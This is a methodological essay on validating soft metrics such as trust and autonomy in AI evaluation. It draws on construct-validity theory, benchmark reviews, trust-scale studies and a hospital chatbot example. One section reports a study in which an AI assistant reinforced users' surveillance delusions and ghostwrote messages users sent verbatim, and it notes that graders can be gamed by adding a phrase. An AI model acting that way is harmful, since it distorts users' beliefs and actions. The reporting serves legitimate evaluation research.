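Detailed rules settle borderline cases. If the AI recommends a job because the user said she values stability, the rater records at most a potential distortion of action. If the AI recommends the job for its higher pay, and she never said money mattered, the rater also records a potential distortion of her value judgement, because the AI introduced its own value. An ethics essay that the AI writes for a student counts, but a science essay does not. The rules also include typical numbers of messages for each level but require the rater to use judgement, so the result is closer to an examiner's grade than to a count of linguistic patterns.

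The first row of the table mostly concerns what the AI does, but the other two describe the user as much as the AI. Under the rules, a user who keeps asking for verdicts on small matters can raise a conversation's rating to "mild" even if the AI responds appropriately every time. This is reasonable for a study of how people and assistants interact, but a hospital using the same scale to compare two vendors might penalize the one whose patients are more anxious.

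Sharma and colleagues also rated four amplifying factors, which might make disempowerment more likely but do not count as disempowerment themselves: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as during a personal crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. As the team had expected, potential disempowerment was generally more common where these factors were stronger.

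### How the team checked its raters

The raters were themselves Claude models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, first discarded conversations barely related to the subject, such as purely technical work, leaving 110,233, or about 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated those. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations in the main sample. The researchers instead saw statistics and machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

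To check Opus against human judgement, the team used conversations on which users had left feedback. One person rated 50 of them on seven scales, three for the distortions and four for the amplifying factors, which gave 350 ratings. Opus gave exactly the same rating in 74 per cent of cases and came within one level in 96 per cent. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human unless the human chose "severe". But the team deliberately included many conversations that looked severe, which made the test harder than a random sample, where almost every correct answer would be "none". Because only one person rated the conversations, we also don't know how often two people would have agreed.

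The team tested the first filter on 5,000 conversations. It discarded 11.7 per cent of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one distortion. Because the test used Opus's ratings as the standard, it would not detect errors that the filter and Opus both made.

Small errors matter more when the thing being measured is rare. Opus rated 0.076 per cent of all conversations, roughly 1,140, as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 200 of the conversations that passed the filter, about 550 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. A check on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise estimates. The figures are probably more useful for showing where the problem is concentrated than how large it is.

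### What the study found

Severe potential was rare for all three distortions, at between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 conversations. Distorted beliefs were the most common, at about one in 1,300, while BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* puts distorted actions at one in 6,000. The order seems to depend on the severity threshold. When the team grouped conversations rated moderate or severe, it had 7,200 for beliefs, 7,883 for value judgements and 13,172 for actions. An evaluator who reported only severe cases would therefore direct a developer towards false beliefs, but including moderate cases would shift the focus to scripts and instructions.

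About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5 per cent for health and wellness and under 1 per cent for software development. Because software accounted for around 40 per cent of use, the overall average is much lower than the figure for personal matters. The health figure is more relevant to a hospital than the average, though its patients will differ from Claude's users.

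In the worst cases, the AI confirmed users' beliefs that they were under organized surveillance or, over dozens of exchanges, wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

They also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent a message the AI had drafted, then returned to write things like "it wasn't me". The team found no actual distortion of value judgements, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because people whose values have shifted may not notice or may not tell the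 chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures as a likely lower bound. That is plausible, although they had only a handful of confirmed examples to check these particular classifiers against.

### Why users approved of the flagged conversations

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues assessed more than 500,000 conversations with such feedback, from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of the users' ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three distortions.

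The result does not show that users prefer to be disempowered, because people who leave feedback are not typical users and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more restrained reply. Timing could also explain part of the difference. Positive ratings rose from around 74 per cent in late 2024 to between 81 and 84 per cent from June 2025. Flagged conversations became more common over the same period, so a disproportionate share of them came from months when users gave higher ratings overall. The team reports a consistent pattern across subjects, but a comparison within each month would be more convincing.

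Approval was still above the baseline where there were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below it where there were signs, often including regret, of distorted actions. This fits the idea that people rate a conversation lower when they realize something went wrong, which people with a false belief usually don't. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may want to defer to an assistant, and may continue to want to.

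Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like. The team tested one on 360 artificial prompts written to get an assistant to take over. Choosing the replies the model scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The model therefore did not favor these replies as the users' ratings did, but it also did little to reduce them.

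This experiment also exposed a weakness in the indicator. In one example, two replies advise a parent to hold firm with a three-year-old who is screaming because the television is off. The grader, again a Claude model, classed one as disempowering because it gave orders, and the other as acceptable because it added that the parent knew the child best. Sharma and colleagues found other pairs of replies that received opposite grades and differed only in a phrase like this. A vendor could improve its score by adding the phrase to every answer, probably without making its users any freer.

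### A company studying its own product

The lead author, who worked at Anthropic, designed and ran all the experiments, and Claude models rated conversations with Claude. The results are unflattering to Claude, which is some reason to believe them. Two of the four authors came from outside Anthropic and supervised the work. *Who's in Charge?* appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, so outside reviewers have examined the paper, though not the private conversations behind it. The team published its rating instructions, so other researchers can apply them to other assistants.

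A company can influence a study by choosing its question, without altering any result. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that AI's influence on people's personal lives is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The study cannot support that statement because its scale runs from no disempowerment to severe disempowerment, with no level for conversations that leave people better off. Anthropic acknowledges that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data.

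### Two definitions of autonomy

Even one company can use different indicators for closely related qualities. In a separate study of 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, Anthropic measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A blunt assistant could score perfectly on that measure and still make all of its users' decisions for them.

The hospital faces a similar choice if it wants its chatbot to support patients' autonomy. Sharma and colleagues cite the philosopher Carina Prunkl's distinction between autonomy as authenticity (pursuing goals that are truly one's own) and autonomy as agency (being able to pursue one's goals and influence the world). Suppose chatbot A never suggests what should matter to a patient, but writes every message to the doctor for her. Chatbot B teaches patients to prepare for appointments themselves, but keeps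 urging them to put safety before comfort. With the invented figures below, A does better on authenticity and B does better on agency.

| Level | Autonomy as authenticity | Autonomy as agency |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | "Supports the user's autonomy", in all its meanings | The same |
| Systematized concept | The chatbot leaves it to patients to decide what matters to them. Indicator: whether it presses a value that the patient has not expressed | The chatbot makes patients better able to pursue their goals. Indicator: whether they can manage relevant tasks without it |
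| Measurement instrument | Two trained raters read transcripts, using written guidelines with examples | After a month, a nurse gives patients three tasks to do without the chatbot, such as preparing questions for a doctor |
| Measurements | Conversations with such pressure: A 3 per cent, B 12 per cent | Patients who complete all three tasks: A 45 per cent, B 70 per cent |

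## What would show that a soft metric is valid?

If two raters read the same transcripts and agree almost perfectly that chatbot A presses its own values on patients less often than chatbot B, their agreement shows that the measurement is reliable. But both raters may be marking down chatbot B for its brusque tone, in which case their ratings would have little to do with autonomy. Ruling this out requires evidence of construct validity. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what such evidence must show, and their main accounts lead to different tests.

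### Four accounts of validity

Psychologists could already validate a test by comparing its scores with a criterion they trusted, such as later job performance, or by showing that its questions sampled an agreed body of material. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposed a method for tests where neither was possible, including many personality tests. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws, often only statistical, that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. If a test measures the construct, its scores should behave as the network predicts.

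Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also rise with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, but are almost unrelated to social class or career aims, anxiety is the better explanation. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the study may be at fault, and researchers have to decide which to doubt.

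This kind of validation convinces only people who accept the network. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists, one of whom counts only open assault as aggressiveness while the other includes repressed hostility. From the same evidence, the first could conclude that a test doesn't work and the second that it does. If the hospital validated a rubric that deducts points for arguing with Maria, the two nurses who disagree about respecting her decision could likewise draw opposite conclusions about the rubric.

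Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, took a broader view. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) describes validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions based on it. This judgement includes the social consequences of testing, but a bad outcome doesn't automatically make a score invalid. Suppose the hospital buys the chatbot with the best autonomy score, and some patients then stop taking drugs they need. If this happens because the score ignored whether patients understood their choices, the outcome counts against the metric's validity. If the patients understood their choices and still stopped, Messick would regard the outcome as a policy problem.

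Michael Kane asked for an explicit argument linking a score to its use, with evidence where the argument most needs support. According to Messick, Kane illustrated this by examining seven assumptions behind a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. The hospital's argument might be that the raters followed the guidelines, that the conversations they read resemble the rest, that patients feel the pressure the raters see, and that a chatbot putting less pressure on patients is the better one to buy. Even perfect evidence for the first two claims would not settle the last. Messick cautions that people can overlook an assumption. He points out that Kane's own analysis did not consider whether skill in one part of algebra should make up for weakness in another, as a total score allows.

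Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give the simplest account in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They say researchers should study how the attribute produces the scores, rather than how it correlates with other attributes. The hospital would therefore investigate how Maria arrives at her answer to a questionnaire item about whether the chatbot respects her decisions. She might base it on particular conversations, or only on her gratitude to the ward.

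*Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) contrasts Borsboom's view that validity is a property of instruments with Messick's view that it is a property of inferences. The difference matters when somebody misuses a sound instrument. For example, a vendor could use an accurate trust questionnaire to find the most persuasive version of a chatbot, then advertise that version as the most trustworthy. The questionnaire would still be valid on Borsboom's account, but on Messick's the vendor's inference from trust to trustworthiness would not be.

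The causal account also suits some criteria better than others. Maria's trust is a state of mind that could plausibly cause her answers. Trustworthiness may be just a name for several properties, such as competence and honesty, in which case it could not cause anything itself. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, raises a similar doubt about whether a language model possesses reasoning as an internal attribute or only behaves as if it did. He notes that some philosophers and psychologists treat the accounts as complementary. An evaluator can use a network to say what a construct means, look for causes where they may exist, and write an argument for each use of the score. For a hospital, combining the accounts this way is probably more sensible than choosing one.

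### The neglected question of value

A questionnaire can produce the predicted results and still leave out most of what people care about. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, accept the logic of construct validation, that a measure should fit with theory and with everything else people know about the construct. They object, as Alexandrova does elsewhere, that in practice researchers focus on statistical tests and neglect the question of what well-being is.

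One of their examples is PANAS, a popular questionnaire about positive and negative moods. Its designers shortened a long list of English mood words using factor analysis, which identifies groups of answers that vary together. They kept "attentive" and "alert" but dropped joy, sadness and anxiety. The dropped words may have been statistically redundant, but most people would consider joy much more important than alertness in describing a happy life.

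Statistical tests may also fail to show which of two measures is better. In one global survey, people's overall evaluations of their lives correlated more with material prosperity, while their reported feelings correlated more with being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Both patterns are plausible, so both measures could pass the usual tests. Some researchers preferred life evaluations because they responded more to circumstances such as income. Alexandrova and Haybron reply that this preference assumes such circumstances matter most for well-being, which is part of the dispute.

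They propose an additional requirement, normative validity, under which a measure must reflect what is important about its construct. As a first step, they would accept a brief discussion of this in validation articles. For autonomy, researchers would have to explain why a patient should care about the indicator. Freedom from pressure and the ability to manage without the chatbot might both correlate with fewer complaints, but no correlation would show which of the two deserves more weight.

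Alexandrova and Haybron don't try to establish how widespread the problem is. The statistical side of validation may also be weak. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Better practice would still not satisfy every sceptic. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (2023) argues that construct validation cannot answer sceptics whose doubts rest on a form of non-naturalism, roughly the view that empirical methods alone cannot settle what well-being is.

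### Six kinds of evidence

Suppose an LLM judge scores each of the chatbot's conversations from 0 to 2 for respecting the patient's decision. The hospital could collect six kinds of evidence on whether this respect score is valid.

Face validity is whether the measure looks reasonable. The hospital could show the rubric and twenty scored conversations to patients and nurses who had no part in writing it. If they kept judging conversations pushy that had scored 2 points, that would count against the score. This is weak evidence, because an invalid measure can look reasonable and a valid one can look wrong. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of how hot something feels.

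For content validity, evaluators check whether the measure covers the important parts of the construct and nothing else. They could list what the definition of respect includes, such as offering the options and accepting a refusal, and match each part to a line in the rubric. They should also make sure the sample contains refusals, since a chatbot can easily respect a patient who agrees with it. Messick calls a missing part construct underrepresentation. A line that rewards politeness would add what he calls construct-irrelevant variance, which is differences in scores caused by something other than respect. His example is a test of subject knowledge whose needlessly difficult wording makes poor readers' scores too low, and a patient questionnaire could easily have the same fault.

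Convergent evidence comes from comparing the score with another measure of the same thing. For example, trained nurses could rate the same conversations without seeing the judge's points, and a low correlation between the two would be evidence against the metric. Wallach and colleagues add that a mismatch points to a faulty instrument if both measures follow the same definition, but if the definitions differ, the fault could be in either the definition or the instrument.

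Discriminant evidence requires measures of things the score is not supposed to capture, such as friendliness or the length of the answers. High correlations with these would count against the score. Cronbach and Meehl show how to use such a correlation to estimate roughly the minimum share of a score's variation that is irrelevant. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.60 between respect and friendliness would make at least 36 per cent of the variation irrelevant, provided that the hospital had defined the two as independent. Often, though, the concepts being compared are related. Demeaning text tends to be hostile as well, so Wallach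 and colleagues would be suspicious if measures of the two were almost identical or very dissimilar.

To test predictive validity, the hospital would record the scores first and check outcomes later. It might expect patients whose conversations scored low to complain of pressure more often, or to reverse their decisions and regret it. The score would fail if it predicted these outcomes no better than a guess. The prediction must also be one that could fail. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of crediting a language model with a human-like personality because its average scores resemble people's, a test the model can hardly fail. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. Because the questionnaire reverses the scoring of some questions, a model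 that gives the same answer to every question can also score near the middle.

Consequential evidence concerns what happens when people act on the score. If vendors know that hospitals use the respect score, they might train a chatbot never to mention a risk twice. The score would rise, but a patient who misread the first warning would not get another. This would count against the metric, because the chatbot would score higher for staying silent when respect calls for an explanation. Wallach and colleagues describe a comparable effect, in which a measure of demeaning text leads a developer to suppress outputs that disabled people want when writing about their own lives. They list consequential validity as a separate lens, although Messick insisted that consequences were an aspect of construct validity, not a separate type of validity.

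Evidence from one group of people may not carry over to another. Sühr and colleagues explain this with a standard equation for a person's answer to question *i*:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the person's true level of the construct, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on it, αᵢ is a baseline, and εᵢ is noise. Suppose older patients are more polite and rate everything half a point higher. Their αᵢ is larger, so an older and a younger patient who trust the chatbot equally will give different answers. Psychologists call it measurement invariance when people with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers, whatever their group. A certifier who compares patients' ratings from two hospitals needs evidence of measurement invariance, because otherwise the hospital with older patients may appear to have the better chatbot.

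### Two criteria measured in three ways

Convergent and discriminant evidence are more informative together. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observe that every score reflects both a trait and a method. For example, a questionnaire answer depends partly on the question and partly on how the person fills in questionnaires. To separate the two, researchers have to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

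Suppose the hospital wants to measure how trustworthy a chatbot was with each of 300 patients who used it for a month, and how well it supported their autonomy. The patients fill in a questionnaire on both criteria, and an LLM judge scores their transcripts on both. A nurse also observes each patient for half an hour. She counts how many of the necessary warnings about the patient's medicines the chatbot gives, and how many everyday tasks, such as preparing questions for a doctor, the patient can do without it. The correlations below are invented. T stands for trustworthiness, A stands for support for autonomy, and the figures in parentheses are reliabilities.

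| | Questionnaire T | Questionnaire A | Judge T | Judge A | Observation T | Observation A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire T | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Questionnaire A | 0.72 | (0.87) | | | | |
| Judge T | 0.30 | 0.27 | (0.93) | | | |
| Judge A | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.78 | (0.91) | | |
| Observation T | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.20 | (0.78) | |
| Observation A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 | (0.80) |

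Campbell and Fiske would first want different methods of measuring the same criterion to correlate. The questionnaire and the judge correlate modestly, at 0.30 for trustworthiness and 0.26 for autonomy, while the questionnaire and the nurse's observations barely correlate. Each of these correlations should also be higher than those between different criteria measured by different methods. The autonomy correlation of 0.26 fails this test because the judge's autonomy score correlates slightly better, at 0.28, with the patients' answers about trustworthiness.

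The third comparison shows the clearest failure. A measure of trustworthiness should correlate more with another measure of trustworthiness than with a measure of autonomy that uses the same method. But the questionnaire's trustworthiness and autonomy scores correlate at 0.72, and the judge's at 0.78, both far above any agreement between methods. Campbell and Fiske also compare the pattern of correlations among traits across methods, which requires at least three traits.

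A shared influence within each method explains the figures better than a real link between trustworthiness and support for autonomy. A real link should also be visible across methods, and there it is weak. Suppose that 20 per cent of the variation in every score comes from the criterion itself, 60 per cent from a general impression of the chatbot that is specific to the method, and the rest from noise. Questionnaire scores for two unrelated criteria would then correlate at 0.60, while a questionnaire score and a judge's score for the same criterion would correlate at only 0.20.

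For patients, the general impression might be whether they like the chatbot, and for the judge it might be the chatbot's tone. When a general impression influences ratings of specific traits, psychologists call it a halo effect. In a 1920 study that Campbell and Fiske cite, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. Campbell and Fiske also reanalysed data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. The children's ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but their ratings of each trait correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at 0.10 to 0.16.

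The hospital's agreement of 0.30 between patients and judge may be inflated. If a warm tone sways both, they are not independent methods, and part of their agreement comes from the tone. The low correlations with observation are also ambiguous, because half an hour with a nurse may be too narrow a test of either criterion. Even so, the hospital would have no grounds for publishing separate scores for trustworthiness and autonomy from the questionnaire. It could publish one score for general impression, or replace broad questions with specific ones, such as whether the chatbot raised a decision again after the patient had made it.

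### How often benchmark designers check validity

Designers of technical benchmarks face the same problem when they give a test a name like "reasoning" or "harmlessness". To see how well they deal with it, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then chose the final 445 and coded how the designers of each benchmark defined its subject, selected tasks, scored answers and justified their claims.

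About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, and 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. 53.4 per cent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The 53.4 per cent is a generous count, because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. More specific evidence was less common, with about 35 per cent comparing the benchmark with others on similar subjects and 31 per cent comparing it with a more realistic setting. Bean and colleagues also describe how a convenient source of questions can distort a test. Exams taken without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on them will not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

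Uncertainty matters even for simple counts. If chatbot A presses its values on users in 3 of 100 conversations and chatbot B does so in 12 of 100, the difference is 9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 16. B is probably worse, but perhaps only slightly. Uncertainty matters more when the best systems have similar scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation, meaning that top systems' results bunch together, in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

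The review's figures are themselves soft metrics, since they depend on experts' judgements of what counts as contested or as evidence. Two reviewers coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a question with two possible answers, this would mean agreement about 76 per cent of the time, so differences of a few percentage points in the review's figures are weak evidence. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Only some of the benchmarks it covers used soft metrics. Human ratings were used in 13 per cent and LLM judges in 17 per cent, while most relied at least partly on exact matches with a correct answer. Alignment benchmarks, which are closest to the criteria that concern the hospital, often had contested definitions.

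### Networks for benchmarks

Freiesleben thinks benchmark designers should build a nomological network before they write any questions. For reasoning, he would start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely accepted model of human abilities. It treats reasoning as a broad ability that appears in narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. In his example, reasoning should also correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence.

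The designers would next build a benchmark for each task and combine the results into a weighted reasoning score. They would then compute scores for many models and check whether the correlations match the network. If models with excellent reasoning scores had poor working memory, either the benchmarks or the network would need revision. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine-learning researchers are only beginning to validate them rigorously. He adds that these researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can run the same model on as many tasks as they like, while human subjects get tired.

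The network is the hard part because a theory of human abilities may not describe language models. A model could have strong reasoning and weak memory even if nothing is wrong with the tests. Freiesleben starts from the human theory anyway, since readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense. Sühr and colleagues are less willing to borrow from psychology, arguing that researchers calibrate a psychological test for a particular population, so its scores don't have the same meaning for a language model until someone validates it again. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Freiesleben also expects the network to change and requires new validation of the tests.

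There is no equivalent of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory for trustworthiness or autonomy. The ease of testing models also helps less here, because many of the predictions concern patients. Many models share training data and methods, so correlations across fifty of them provide less evidence than correlations across fifty independent models would. And a network that fits the data could still be wrong about causes. Still, an evaluator can start with a small network. For the respect score, it might contain four predictions: the score falls when the chatbot reopens a decision, a warmer tone leaves it unchanged, nurses' ratings agree with it, and patients report more pressure when the score is low.

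### An order of work and what it costs

Most organisations will not be able to test everything at once. Messick repeats Lee Cronbach's advice to set priorities by how uncertain a point is, how much a study would reveal about it, what the study would cost and how much it would help people agree. For the respect score, this suggests roughly the following order. The hours are estimates for the hospital, based on six minutes for a person to rate a conversation and ten to rewrite one.

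| Step | Result that should stop the work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the definition, the decision it will serve and the predictions | Nobody can name a finding that would count against the score | Two or three meetings |
| 2. Discuss the definition and some scored conversations with patients and nurses | They find that something important is missing, or reject the values behind it | Two group sessions and a week of revision |
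| 3. Have two people rate 100 conversations separately, then compare them with the LLM judge | The people disagree with each other, or the judge disagrees with both | 20 hours of rating |
| 4. Rewrite 50 conversations twice, once to reopen a decision and once only to sound warmer | The score ignores the reopened decision or rises with the warmth | About 17 hours of writing |
| 5. Measure several criteria by several methods with 300 patients | Criteria correlate more within a method than methods do within a criterion | 150 hours of nurses' time, and a few months |
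| 6. Follow patients to see whether scores predict how they fare | The scores predict nothing that matters to patients | A research project with ethical review, lasting a year or more |
| 7. Monitor complaints and side effects once the score is in use | Scores rise while patients fare no better | Some hours every month, plus steps 3 and 4 again after each change of model or judge |

Step 4 is probably the most useful for the effort it takes. It tests Borsboom's condition most directly, because the evaluator changes the attribute and checks whether the score changes too, and with an AI system this takes days. It would also have shown Sharma and colleagues early on that a single phrase could sway their grader. If the judge fails this test, the hospital can save the 150 hours of nurses' time.

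The steps can be done in a different order. If patients and nurses already accept the definition and doubt only whether the score matters for health, the hospital should start planning the follow-up study early. A developer choosing between two drafts of a chatbot might reasonably stop after step 4, but Wallach and colleagues expect stronger evidence when the stakes are high, as they are for people who take blood thinners. Until a metric has that evidence, Cronbach and Meehl would use it only to suggest things to check by other means. A low respect score would then be a good reason for a nurse to read the conversation, but not for the hospital to reject the chatbot.

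## Do trust questionnaires and reliance measures capture trust?

Unlike the hospital's respect score, trust already has questionnaires that researchers have used for decades. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Other researchers record what people do with an AI system's advice. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so the two methods can give different results even when both work well. Each method also has its own faults.

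### A scale built from words

The most common of these questionnaires is the Trust between People and Automation scale. Users rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive". *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force, proposed the scale, and a journal version followed in 2000.

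Jian and colleagues began with a long list of words, which seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped them cut to 96. Another 120 people rated how close each word was to trust or to distrust. Thirty more people compared 30 of the words in pairs, but only ten of these people did so with machines in mind. The team grouped similar words and wrote statements from the groups, so "sneaky" and "steal" became "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". Nobody rated an actual system in any of these studies. An expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) says that the team did not report how it turned words into statements, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements.

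This method also explains why the scale originally had a single score. When people rated a word as close to trust, they rated it as far from distrust, and the two ratings correlated at about −0.95 across all the words. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. The correlation is good evidence about how people use the two words, but a person can still trust and distrust the same system. Maria, for example, may trust the chatbot on vitamins and distrust it on drug interactions.

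Researchers who study AI often change only "the system" to "the AI" in the scale. Scharowski and colleagues point out that people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called, so a reworded scale needs new validation, which it rarely gets. The statements may also take on a new meaning when applied to AI. Few people would call cruise control deceptive, but a chatbot can make false statements in a sincere tone. Researchers also disagree on how to score the scale. Some reverse the negative items and average all twelve, while others calculate separate scores for trust and distrust.

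The scale may also bias answers in a system's favour. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, reports evidence of a skew towards positive ratings. An average above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that users trust a system more than they doubt it.

### Factor analysis and internal consistency

Psychologists use factor analysis to decide whether twelve answers should be combined into one score or two. If a single attitude lies behind all the answers, people with more of it will agree more with every positive statement and less with every negative one, and this will account for all the correlations among the answers. If answers to the negative statements correlate more strongly with each other than one attitude can explain, there is probably a second factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers fix the number of factors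 in advance, work out which correlations the model implies, and compare these with the observed ones.

Internal consistency is a form of reliability. It is high when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* statements with an average correlation of *r* is roughly:

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A high Cronbach's alpha does not show that a questionnaire's statements measure one thing. Seven statements with an average correlation of 0.70 have an alpha of 0.94. Two sets of six statements that correlate at 0.70 within each set and at zero between the sets have an average correlation of about 0.32, yet the alpha for all twelve is still 0.85, which researchers usually consider good.

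### Testing the scale on chatbots and cars

Scharowski and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the scale for AI. They showed 1,485 adults in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with the AI working well in one and failing in the other. When working well, the chatbot answered simple questions correctly and the car drove safely through a city. In the failure videos, the chatbot said things like 50 is bigger than 5,000 and the sky is brown, and the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants filled in the trust scale and questionnaires about their mood and their trust in that particular situation. The team used the resulting 2,970 sets of answers to compare the two ways of scoring.

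| Index of fit | What it shows | Threshold | One factor | Trust and distrust separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Improvement over a model in which the answers are unrelated | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| RMSEA | Misfit, allowing for the model's complexity | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | Typical gap between real and implied correlations | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |

The one-factor model failed on all three indices. The two-factor model fitted much better, but its RMSEA still missed the threshold by a wide margin. Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately, which is the right choice between these two models, although a third might fit better. Internal consistency was high, with an alpha of 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items.

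The scores also differed as the team had predicted before collecting the data. Trust averaged 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 for the good car and 2.06 for the bad one. Distrust was higher for the bad versions, at 4.81 compared with 2.31 for the chatbots and 4.95 compared with 2.90 for the cars.

This was an easy test, because almost any question would have separated these videos, including whether viewers liked the AI or thought it clever. A trust scale that did not react to a chatbot with a brown sky would be useless, so the result rules out only a complete failure. Trust scores correlated with positive mood at only 0.41, so they do not just measure mood. But the study did not measure liking separately, and a general good or bad impression of the AI could explain much of the difference in trust scores.

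The viewers also had nothing at stake themselves. Scharowski and colleagues adopt a definition of trust that requires uncertainty and vulnerability, but viewers rated the risk in the good chatbot video at about 8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their answers may have described confidence that the chatbot gets simple facts right, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, rather than trust. Someone who takes blood thinners and asks a chatbot about ibuprofen is vulnerable because a wrong answer could harm them.

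Real failures are often much harder to see, and a trust score can only reflect failures that people notice. If the hospital's chatbot gives Maria a plausible but wrong answer, she has no reason to trust it less, and a valid questionnaire should show that her trust has not changed.

### Are trust and distrust opposites?

In the video study, trust and distrust correlated at −0.70. Scharowski and colleagues contrast this with the near-perfect correlation in the original research, but that correlation came from comparing words, while theirs came from comparing people's ratings of a system. The relationship is probably weaker than −0.70, because that figure combines viewers of good and bad videos, and the difference between the videos pushed trust and distrust in opposite directions. Among people who saw the same kind of video, the study's effect sizes imply a correlation of about −0.5.

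The two factors may come from how the items are worded. All the trust items are positive statements and all the distrust items are negative, and some people misread negative statements or answer them carelessly. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could produce two factors, as it has in usability questionnaires. They argue, however, that theory supports the distinction and that the two scores relate differently to mood. Positive mood correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, whereas the correlations should be equal in size if trust and distrust are opposites. But the same imbalance would appear if some people gave higher ratings to every item. Researchers could test the wording explanation by adding negative statements about trust, such as "I would not count on the AI", and checking whether they group with the trust items or the distrust items.

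McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors, using written scenarios about cars, virtual assistants and other applications. They kept a single total score, partly because its internal consistency (alpha) was high. A high alpha is a poor reason to combine two factors into one score, as the example with two unrelated sets shows.

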